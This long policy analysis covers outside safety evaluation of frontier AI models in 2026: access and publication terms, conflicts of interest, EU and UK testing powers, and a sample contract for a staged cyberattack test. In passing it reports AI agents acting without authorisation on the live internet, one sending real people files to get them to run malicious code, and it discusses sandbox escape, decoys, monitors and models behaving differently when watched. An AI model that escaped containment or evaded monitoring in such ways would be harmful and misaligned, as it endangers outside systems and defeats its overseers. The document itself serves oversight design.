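On 15 October Anthropic announced terms close to those it had told Reuters it was offering established evaluators. METR's six employees have the near-employee access described earlier, which excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reported that Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

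According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its supervisor or decline to renew the inspection.

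Limits on what evaluators may see deserve as much attention as limits on what they may publish, because readers can see where a report was redacted but not which documents METR never received. Reuters reported that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report, which partly solves this problem. The exclusion for privileged material needs particular care, because a company can make an awkward conversation look privileged by copying in a lawyer. In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department accused the company of training employees to do this. American law protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a testing agreement should say that evaluators can still get those facts from logs and staff.

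METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

If Anthropic used its approval right to remove a poor result, SecureBio would have to publish nothing to keep to its own rule against such redactions. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, so SecureBio is writing about the company that will decide whether it gets them.

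Anthropic justifies a trial period on the grounds that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship. That is fair for a first project, but the trial should end on a fixed date unless the evaluator has broken a security or confidentiality rule, so that promotion does not depend on whether Anthropic liked the report.

METR has since published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews are weak evidence of how the new terms work, because METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and had already published unfavourable conclusions about one of them. A better test will be METR's first report on something that Anthropic did not choose to write about.

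### What evaluators asked for and what OpenAI agreed to

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms for any developer. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. Mother Jones reports that, for experiments on unreleased models, METR ideally wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. In September, the evaluators' open letter had already set out similar minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and broad access. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

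OpenAI published its own principles that month. Under these principles, companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before a test. Assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, but companies may protect sensitive information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) counts seven principles and notes that one gives companies time to fix problems before the findings are published.

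Delaying publication to allow time for repairs is sensible when a report describes a flaw that somebody could exploit. It makes less sense when the report finds that managers ignored a warning, because a software update can't fix that. Any delay also needs a deadline, or the company could block the report by never fixing the problem. An agreement could allow 90 days for exploitable flaws, as security researchers usually do, and a much shorter period for everything else.

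On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments. Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed of those made public. Its researchers can see training code, data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions they have agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

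Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on whether OpenAI would detect a model that worked against it. According to Apollo's summary of the publication terms, reproduced by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

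The terms for conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If the logs are missing too, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company the most control over facts it never wrote down, which interviews are best at uncovering. A fairer clause would let the evaluator publish an unconfirmed account, alongside OpenAI's denial, if two employees gave it separately.

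The other assessors have different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, during which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and report to both the company and the public. METR can set its own priorities within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. OpenAI has protocols for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication periods, which improve on contracts that simply required approval. Apollo's publication terms resemble those in METR's agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how freely evaluators can investigate before they write.

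### The Hugging Face investigation as a test

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what such terms can and can't protect. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI over six days and published their report in August, before any of the autumn agreements.

Limited access hindered the investigators more than censorship did. They received the fuller transcripts only on the last visit, and there was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. The investigators needed complete data at the start and more time to read it, which a right to publish freely would not have given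 them.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also disclosed what kinds of changes they had made, which most contracts would not have required.

Emphasis and tone are hard to check from outside. If a company persuades an evaluator to move a finding from the summary to an appendix, the report still contains every fact, but far fewer people will read that finding. METR and Redwood also acknowledged that worry about deterring other developers from inviting investigators after an incident had shaped some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting, an influence that did not depend on OpenAI having a veto.

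METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process silently at any time and that METR had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

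An agreement can expose pressure on a draft by requiring the provider to comment in writing and letting the evaluator publish those comments with its responses. Some scientific journals already publish reviewers' comments beside the papers. Publishing the comments would not reveal what an evaluator decided to leave out before the provider saw the draft. To avoid such omissions, the evaluator needs to know that it will get access to the next model whatever it reports about the current one. A framework agreement covering several releases can provide that assurance.

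### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. That rule is essential, but assessors can still hope for another contract.

METR avoids part of the problem because it has accepted no funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction. It can afford to do this because it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators could do the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model.

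Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that it matters a great deal who pays the evaluator. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and evaluating an AI model takes more judgement than measuring pollution. It is still the best evidence for paying evaluators from a shared fund and having someone other than the provider choose them.

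Until such a fund exists, a provider should agree to a fixed fee in advance and pay it whatever the evaluator finds. The agreement should also fix the amount of free model access. Otherwise the provider could punish a critical evaluator by reducing that access, without cancelling anything.

### Other business between the parties

Faculty, Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator, belongs to Accenture, which has a much larger business helping companies adopt AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

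Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress prohibited auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. A similar rule would disqualify Faculty for as long as Accenture builds products and services on Claude. That may be too strict while there are so few qualified evaluators. At a minimum, the value of the other business should be published, and Accenture staff who earn money from Claude should have no role in the report.

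Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He is probably right, and although the work may make OpenAI's models safer, OpenAI should not count it as independent scrutiny.

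Limits on evaluators working for rivals mostly protect the provider. Readers also need protection, because an evaluator who expects a job offer from the provider may judge it too leniently. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. A testing agreement could similarly bar the provider from hiring members of the assessment team for a year after the report.

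### Protection against retaliation

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they were, the dismissals may weaken later assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

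OpenAI's terms for Apollo do little to reassure nervous employees. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a manager needs a private conversation, and this rule alerts the company before it begins.

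Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR is better, although it does not protect employees legally. A provider should promise in writing that employees may raise safety concerns with embedded evaluators without a manager's permission or fear of discipline. The promise can exclude a short list of things that nobody needs to share in these conversations, such as passwords, model weights and customers' data. Employees should see the promise, because a clause in a confidential contract will not reassure someone who has never read it.

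## Where governments require or restrict testing

Most protections for evaluators and employees today exist because a provider agreed to them. A government can require a provider to accept testing it would have refused, and can also block a test the provider has agreed to. The table sorts the main arrangements of late 2026 by how much choice they leave the provider.

| Kind of arrangement | Examples | Who chooses the evaluator | If the provider refuses |
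|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | CAISI and AISI agreements; the US cyber-testing framework; the White House accord | The government tests the model itself, except under the accord, where the company commissions an assessment | No legal penalty |
| Duty to arrange outside scrutiny | Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code of Practice; Illinois SB 315 | Usually the provider | It breaches the duty, unless an exception applies |
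| Power to test without consent | Article 92 of the EU AI Act | The European Commission | A fine |

### Agreements with CAISI and AISI

The US government's testing agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give the institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied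 versions with reduced safeguards, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

The public knows much less about the conditions of access. "Access before release" could mean three months or three days. It also doesn't specify whether the provider may read CAISI's prompts, who may halt a run that goes wrong, or whether a provider that dislikes the early results can withdraw its model. The agreements may settle these questions privately. But CAISI is part of NIST, whose ARIA form shows that a government tester can publish its terms without revealing anything about a company's model.

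In February 2025, CAISI's predecessor also authorised the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop reports that a company could have its model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. This spares the company a separate test for each government, but the company may share only good results.

AISI depends on companies' cooperation in the same way. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI works with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations that customers never see, and internal security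 information. The researchers had also tried to get around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences as a result.

Anthropic was describing what it had chosen to give, which is little evidence of what AISI could insist on. After AISI's agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in July, AISI announced stricter internet controls and real-time monitoring. But these are a tester's internal rules, and they don't establish whether a provider may monitor the same run, stop it or withdraw from it.

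### The cyber-testing framework and the White House accord

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the US government to develop a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its deadline and was discussing next steps by early August. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, and companies' participation is voluntary.

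The framework is called voluntary, so a company can decline to join. That leaves open whether a company that has joined can leave partway through, what happens to the results if it does, who monitors a run, and who may stop it. These gaps matter more here than they did for NIST's meal-planning chatbots, because the summer's break-ins happened during this kind of test. A company that takes part should get the missing rules in writing before its model attacks anything, and the government's testers should want them just as much.

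The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and looser. President Trump signed it with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and "morally binding". The companies are to monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They are also to keep internal monitoring teams, commission independent outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure faults are fixed.

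The board committees could help evaluators most, because a report to directors is harder to suppress than one to the team launching the model. An evaluator could also ask for the right to take disputes over access to the same committee. But the public may never see a report made to a company's own board. The commitments on monitoring cover what a company does with its own models. They do not give outside assessors the right to watch a run live or stop a dangerous test, and they do not prohibit ending an assessment that is going badly. A company could commission a two-day review on its usual contract, with full approval over the text, and claim to have met its commitments.

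Firmer rules may follow. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump created shortly after the accord, has 120 days to recommend federal policy, and its remit includes how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

### The EU duty to bring in outside evaluators

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the leading models exceed. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail than the Act on how to evaluate a model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they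 comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators assess its model in addition to its own tests. The provider chooses the evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The provider must give them enough access, information and time. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most risks.

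One of the two situations in which a provider can skip outside evaluation is when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. To claim this, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The exception is sensible for minor updates, since few evaluators want to spend a month on a model that has barely changed. But the provider makes the comparison itself, and benchmark scores are better at measuring a model's skills than at predicting how it will behave.

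The other exception applies if the provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are in short supply, but a provider could also create a shortage by offering poor pay, little time and a harsh contract. The secrecy rule makes it easier for a provider to do so, because an evaluator that rejects an overly broad confidentiality clause may no longer count as qualified. The Commission should therefore ask to see the terms offered whenever a provider claims that it found no suitable evaluator.

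Appendix 3.5 is stricter about monitoring than most contracts. The provider may not store or analyse the prompts and answers from an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator with a fixed set of secret questions can refuse permission. An evaluator running a hacking test should give written permission that covers only security monitoring and sets a date for deleting the data.

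Appendix 3.5 does not specify who may pause or stop a run. It doesn't forbid a provider from withdrawing, but it makes withdrawal less useful, because a provider that leaves one evaluator's test after a bad start still has to find another evaluator or justify an exception. The weakness is that the new evaluator may be more lenient.

The Code's rules for models already on the market go further. Under Measure 3.5 (which is separate from the appendix), a signatory must give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable released version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow stated rules. Its disclosure policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the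 danger. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but they cover only evaluators who qualify under the measure, and ordinary users remain bound by the provider's terms.

### Audits of practices under Illinois SB 315

Illinois SB 315 provides for an annual audit of a developer rather than a test of how a model behaves. Such an audit examines whether the company does what it has promised or what the law requires.

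Suppose a company has promised to check every new model for biological risks before release. An auditor can confirm from records, dates and staff interviews that the company kept its promise. That is poor evidence that the model is safe, because the check may have consisted of ten easy questions. An evaluator could spend a week with the same model and find that it helps novices grow a dangerous virus, but still not learn whether anyone in charge read the company's own results, so even a good test score is poor evidence that the company is well run.

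The two also follow different timetables. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in April 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so one annual audit could cover both, and the auditor might start work after customers had stopped using the older model. That delay does little harm if the auditor is looking for habits, such as managers who repeatedly shorten safety tests, but it makes the audit much too late to influence a launch.

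The rights to pause and stop matter less in an audit, because usually no model is running. The auditor mainly needs access to documents and people, and protection from being dismissed for finding a problem. Requiring an audit every year provides some of that protection, because a company that changes auditors after a critical report still has to explain itself to the next auditor.

An auditor could also read all of a provider's testing agreements together, which no single evaluator can do. It could count the outside tests the provider agreed to, paused, left early or kept unpublished, and compare when each of these happened with when staff saw scores. A pattern of leaving after bad results would be much easier to see across twenty contracts than in one. Illinois or any other government with an audit law could ask for these counts without making any contract public.

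### The European Commission's power to test

A provider can avoid most of the scrutiny described so far by refusing, delaying or choosing a friendly evaluator. Article 92 of the EU AI Act limits this by letting the Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can do so to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only after requesting documents under Article 91 and finding them insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

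The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so a provider can't insist on black-box queries alone. In the request, the Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, which will probably resolve many disputes.

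Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 sets the penalty for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. For a provider with annual worldwide turnover T, the highest possible fine is

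max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

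The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation or a fine for refusing one. It may have held structured dialogues privately. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Mythos 5.1 was already out by then. This was not an Article 92 evaluation, but a provider has more reason to offer access when it knows the Commission can demand it.

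The Commission's power under Article 92 covers only models that a provider places on the EU market, so a company can generally avoid it by not offering a model there. This makes it a weak tool for testing a model before release, when a bad result could still prevent harm. The findings may also stay private, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and source code.

The Act also does not say who may halt a run that goes wrong. It leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to further rules that the Commission adopts. For example, an agent could start probing a hospital's network while an expert working for the Commission is testing it. If the provider cut the connection, it would interrupt access that it was legally obliged to give. A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for that, but the provider's staff should not have to guess whether they may step in. The Commission's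 rules or its request for access should allow either side to pause a test briefly for safety, with the lost time restored afterwards.

### When AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

Governments can also prevent an evaluator from testing a model when the provider is willing. AISI had tested Mythos 5 when it first launched but did not get access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a *Financial Times* report that comparable American organisations did get access, and adds that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

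AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month why AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He did not explain who had decided to keep the model in the United States. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

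On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

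That claim seems to conflict with AISI's test of Astra only weeks earlier. The American review of Astra may already have ended, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, since none of these reports dates the request. Mint says only that Anthropic appears to have followed it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the link as established and calls the request a ban.

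The companies could have refused the White House's request to wait, but they had good reason to take it more seriously than a request from a nonprofit. In June the US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that, according to IT Pro, essentially barred foreign users from both models.

Access returned in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a report in *The Telegraph* cited by LBC. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them, according to *The Indian Express*. AISI's evaluation of Argon is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement also does not show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident about testing the latest models but warned that a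 country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The June restrictions are the clearest case of a government overriding a provider's consent to share a model, while Article 92 would let the Commission override a provider's refusal. If the Commission demanded access to a model that American rules barred foreigners from using, the provider would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's. Hosting the test on American servers might not help, since the restriction could apply to foreign users wherever the servers are.

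Putting the American review first also makes foreign testers wait for an agency with less money than theirs. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly made the request about AISI, to help manage the agency. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to the Director and the president's science adviser. This may speed up decisions, but it also gives the people who decide which foreigners may test a model a role in running the American tests.

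### Proposals for new powers

The episode strengthened the case in Britain for a legal right of access. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a model's deployment. The regulator would be separate from AISI.

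That separation is wise, because a power to pause risky tests must also cover the government's own tests. A minister responsible for AISI has a reason to describe its mistakes favourably. Narayan told The Indian Express that AISI had caught and stopped the July incident quickly, although its agents had been acting without authorisation for up to three days.

For now, Parliament and ministers can mostly only make requests of AI companies. The committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, and the company declined (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair wrote back the same day to request a confidential copy (Byrne, 2026). At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation,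 according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

A British access law would help if a company refused access for commercial reasons, since Britain could fine a company that does business there. It would help much less if an American export restriction blocked access, because an American company would probably rather pay a British fine than defy its own government. In that case, an understanding between the two governments would help more than a law.

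A US bill introduced in July 2026 by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment to prevent an imminent catastrophe, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The power to suspend a model is different from the power to test it, and a government needs evidence from tests to decide well when to suspend one.

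### Writing a clause for government intervention

A testing agreement can set out what happens when a government intervenes, though it can't overrule the government. If a government orders the provider to cut off access, the provider should tell the evaluator within one working day which authority issued the order and what it covers, unless the law forbids this. The agreement's terms on partial results, lost days and the reporting of interruptions should still apply as far as the order allows.

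The clause should distinguish binding orders from informal requests. The evaluator shouldn't hold a provider responsible for obeying an order, because the provider has no choice. Complying with an official's informal request is the provider's own decision, so the agreement should treat it as a withdrawal, with the usual notice and reasons. Otherwise, a provider that wanted to escape a test could cite a phone call that nobody else can check.

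The parties also need to consider the nationality of the evaluator's staff. Business Standard reports that the earlier American measure blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to "any foreign national". On its face, that wording could exclude a French biologist who works for an American evaluator in Boston. Before a test begins, an evaluator should know which staff a similar rule would exclude and have others ready to take over their work.

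## A worked agreement for a three-stage test

Clauses that look sound separately can fail when combined. This section puts the main terms into one example contract and applies them to three events. The companies, dates and results are fictional.

Tarn, a nonprofit evaluator, wants to know how well two public models can break into computer networks. The models belong to the providers Alder and Birch. Cordon, a hosting company, is the environment operator. Tarn signs the same framework agreement with each provider and attaches identical schedules. Cordon signs both agreements. The outside owners, a college and an online shop, have each set up a server for the models to attack and signed a permission that Tarn attaches to the stage-three schedule.

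The test starts on Monday 1 February 2027 and takes 20 weekdays: five in a sealed sandbox, ten on a simulated network and five with limited internet access. Each model gets 40 runs in stage one, 40 in stage two and 20 in stage three. Tarn plans to publish its report on Wednesday 24 March.

### Rights at each stage

In the table, "the provider" means the provider of the model concerned.

| Stage | Entry conditions | Who monitors | Who may pause alone | Who may end the stage | Who must agree to resume | What Tarn publishes if a model is withdrawn |
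|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed sandbox, safeguards on | Fixed model version; Cordon has tried every route out; all parties have rehearsed a shutdown | Tarn (transcripts) and Cordon (network) | Tarn, Cordon or the provider | Tarn and the provider together; either alone if nobody can remove a danger | Tarn, Cordon and the provider | Withdrawal notice and all finished runs |
| 2. Simulated network, listed safeguards off | Written list of the filters that are off; second boundary tested; decoy accounts outside the simulated network | As in stage 1, plus the provider's security staff | Tarn, Cordon or the provider | As in stage 1, plus Cordon alone if the boundary fails | Tarn, Cordon and the provider | As in stage 1, with stage 2 marked as partial if unfinished |
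| 3. Internet access to two servers; filters on self-spreading code and deceptive messages back on | Signed permission for each server; owner's contact on duty; all traffic through a monitored gateway | As in stage 2, plus each owner on its own server | Any of the above, or an owner for its own server | Tarn, Cordon or the provider alone after contact with an unlisted system; an owner for its own server at any time | Tarn, Cordon, the provider and the owner of any server involved | As in stage 2, with the owners' names removed if they wish |

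A provider can pause or withdraw only its own model. If Alder could stop Birch's runs, it could spoil a rival's test, and Tarn might have to show Alder some of Birch's results to get the runs restarted. Tarn and Cordon can pause both models, because a fault in the shared environment puts outsiders at risk whichever model is running. At each gate, one model may move on while the other waits, and Tarn records the difference in its report.

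Good behaviour in stage one says little about whether stage two will be safe. A model that tries to leave the sandbox in 5 per cent of its runs would still get through all 40 without a single attempt with a probability of

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

It would also have had its safeguards on. The entry conditions therefore depend on testing the boundaries and the shutdown procedure. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown and giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Tarn's monitors send alerts to people and never to the agent, as Lu advises, because an agent that learns someone is watching may change its behaviour.

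The gateway and the decoy accounts come from voluntary practices that three US agencies, including NIST, published on 16 October 2026. They cover incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and decoys that reveal when an agent has left its intended boundary. Nothing in Tarn's exercises leads to the decoys, so an agent that tries to use one has probably crossed that boundary.

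The list of addresses leaves out any service through which a model could reach other people. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that during AISI's July test, an agent used an online file-transfer service to send files and messages to real people, to try to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. A gateway that permits such a service has little control over who receives the files.

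### The key clauses

These clauses come from Alder's copy. Birch's is the same apart from the names.

1. Permission. Tarn may test version 4.1 of Alder's model with the safeguards named in the schedule switched off. This agreement prevails over Alder's public terms of service.
2. Changes. Any party may narrow the test at once by telephone. Widening it requires the signatures of Tarn, Cordon, Alder and the owner of any system added.
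3. Monitoring. No run may continue without a working monitor. Alder may read Tarn's prompts only for security, and may not use them to train a model or prepare it for a test.
4. Pausing. Tarn, Cordon or Alder may pause a run of Alder's model on reasonable suspicion of danger. Tarn receives a replacement weekday for each weekday wholly or partly lost.
5. Unlisted systems. If a model tries to log in to an unlisted system, probes it, changes it or sends it a message, Tarn must stop the run, whatever caused the model to act and whichever machine it acted from.
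6. Warnings. Whoever confirms the contact must tell the other parties within one hour and the system's owner within 24 hours. No duty of confidentiality may delay a warning.
7. Restarting. A stage resumes when everyone named in the table has confirmed in writing that the repair works. A party that refuses must name the unmet condition.
8. Withdrawal. Alder may withdraw its model at any time by giving written reasons. Tarn must then stop using the model, but may publish the results of every run it has already started, with a notice of the withdrawal.
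9. Publication. Tarn publishes without Alder's approval. Within seven working days of receiving the draft, Alder may remove the kinds of secret listed in the schedule, and Tarn may mark and dispute each removal.
10. Later faults. If Tarn or Cordon finds a material fault in an environment that Alder's runs used, it must tell Alder within two working days and identify those runs. This duty lasts for two years and survives withdrawal.
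11. Records. Tarn and Cordon must keep transcripts and network logs for one year after the test, and a short record of each run for two years. An incident suspends deletion.
12. Reporting danger. Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a danger to a public authority.

Clause 2 deliberately makes adding a target harder than removing one. NIST's ARIA agreement allows changes only in a signed document, which is sensible for adding a target but too slow for removing one at night. Clause 12 adapts another ARIA term, which leaves existing whistleblower protections intact. Clause 9 resembles the terms Reuters reported for the middle tier of Anthropic's evaluators.

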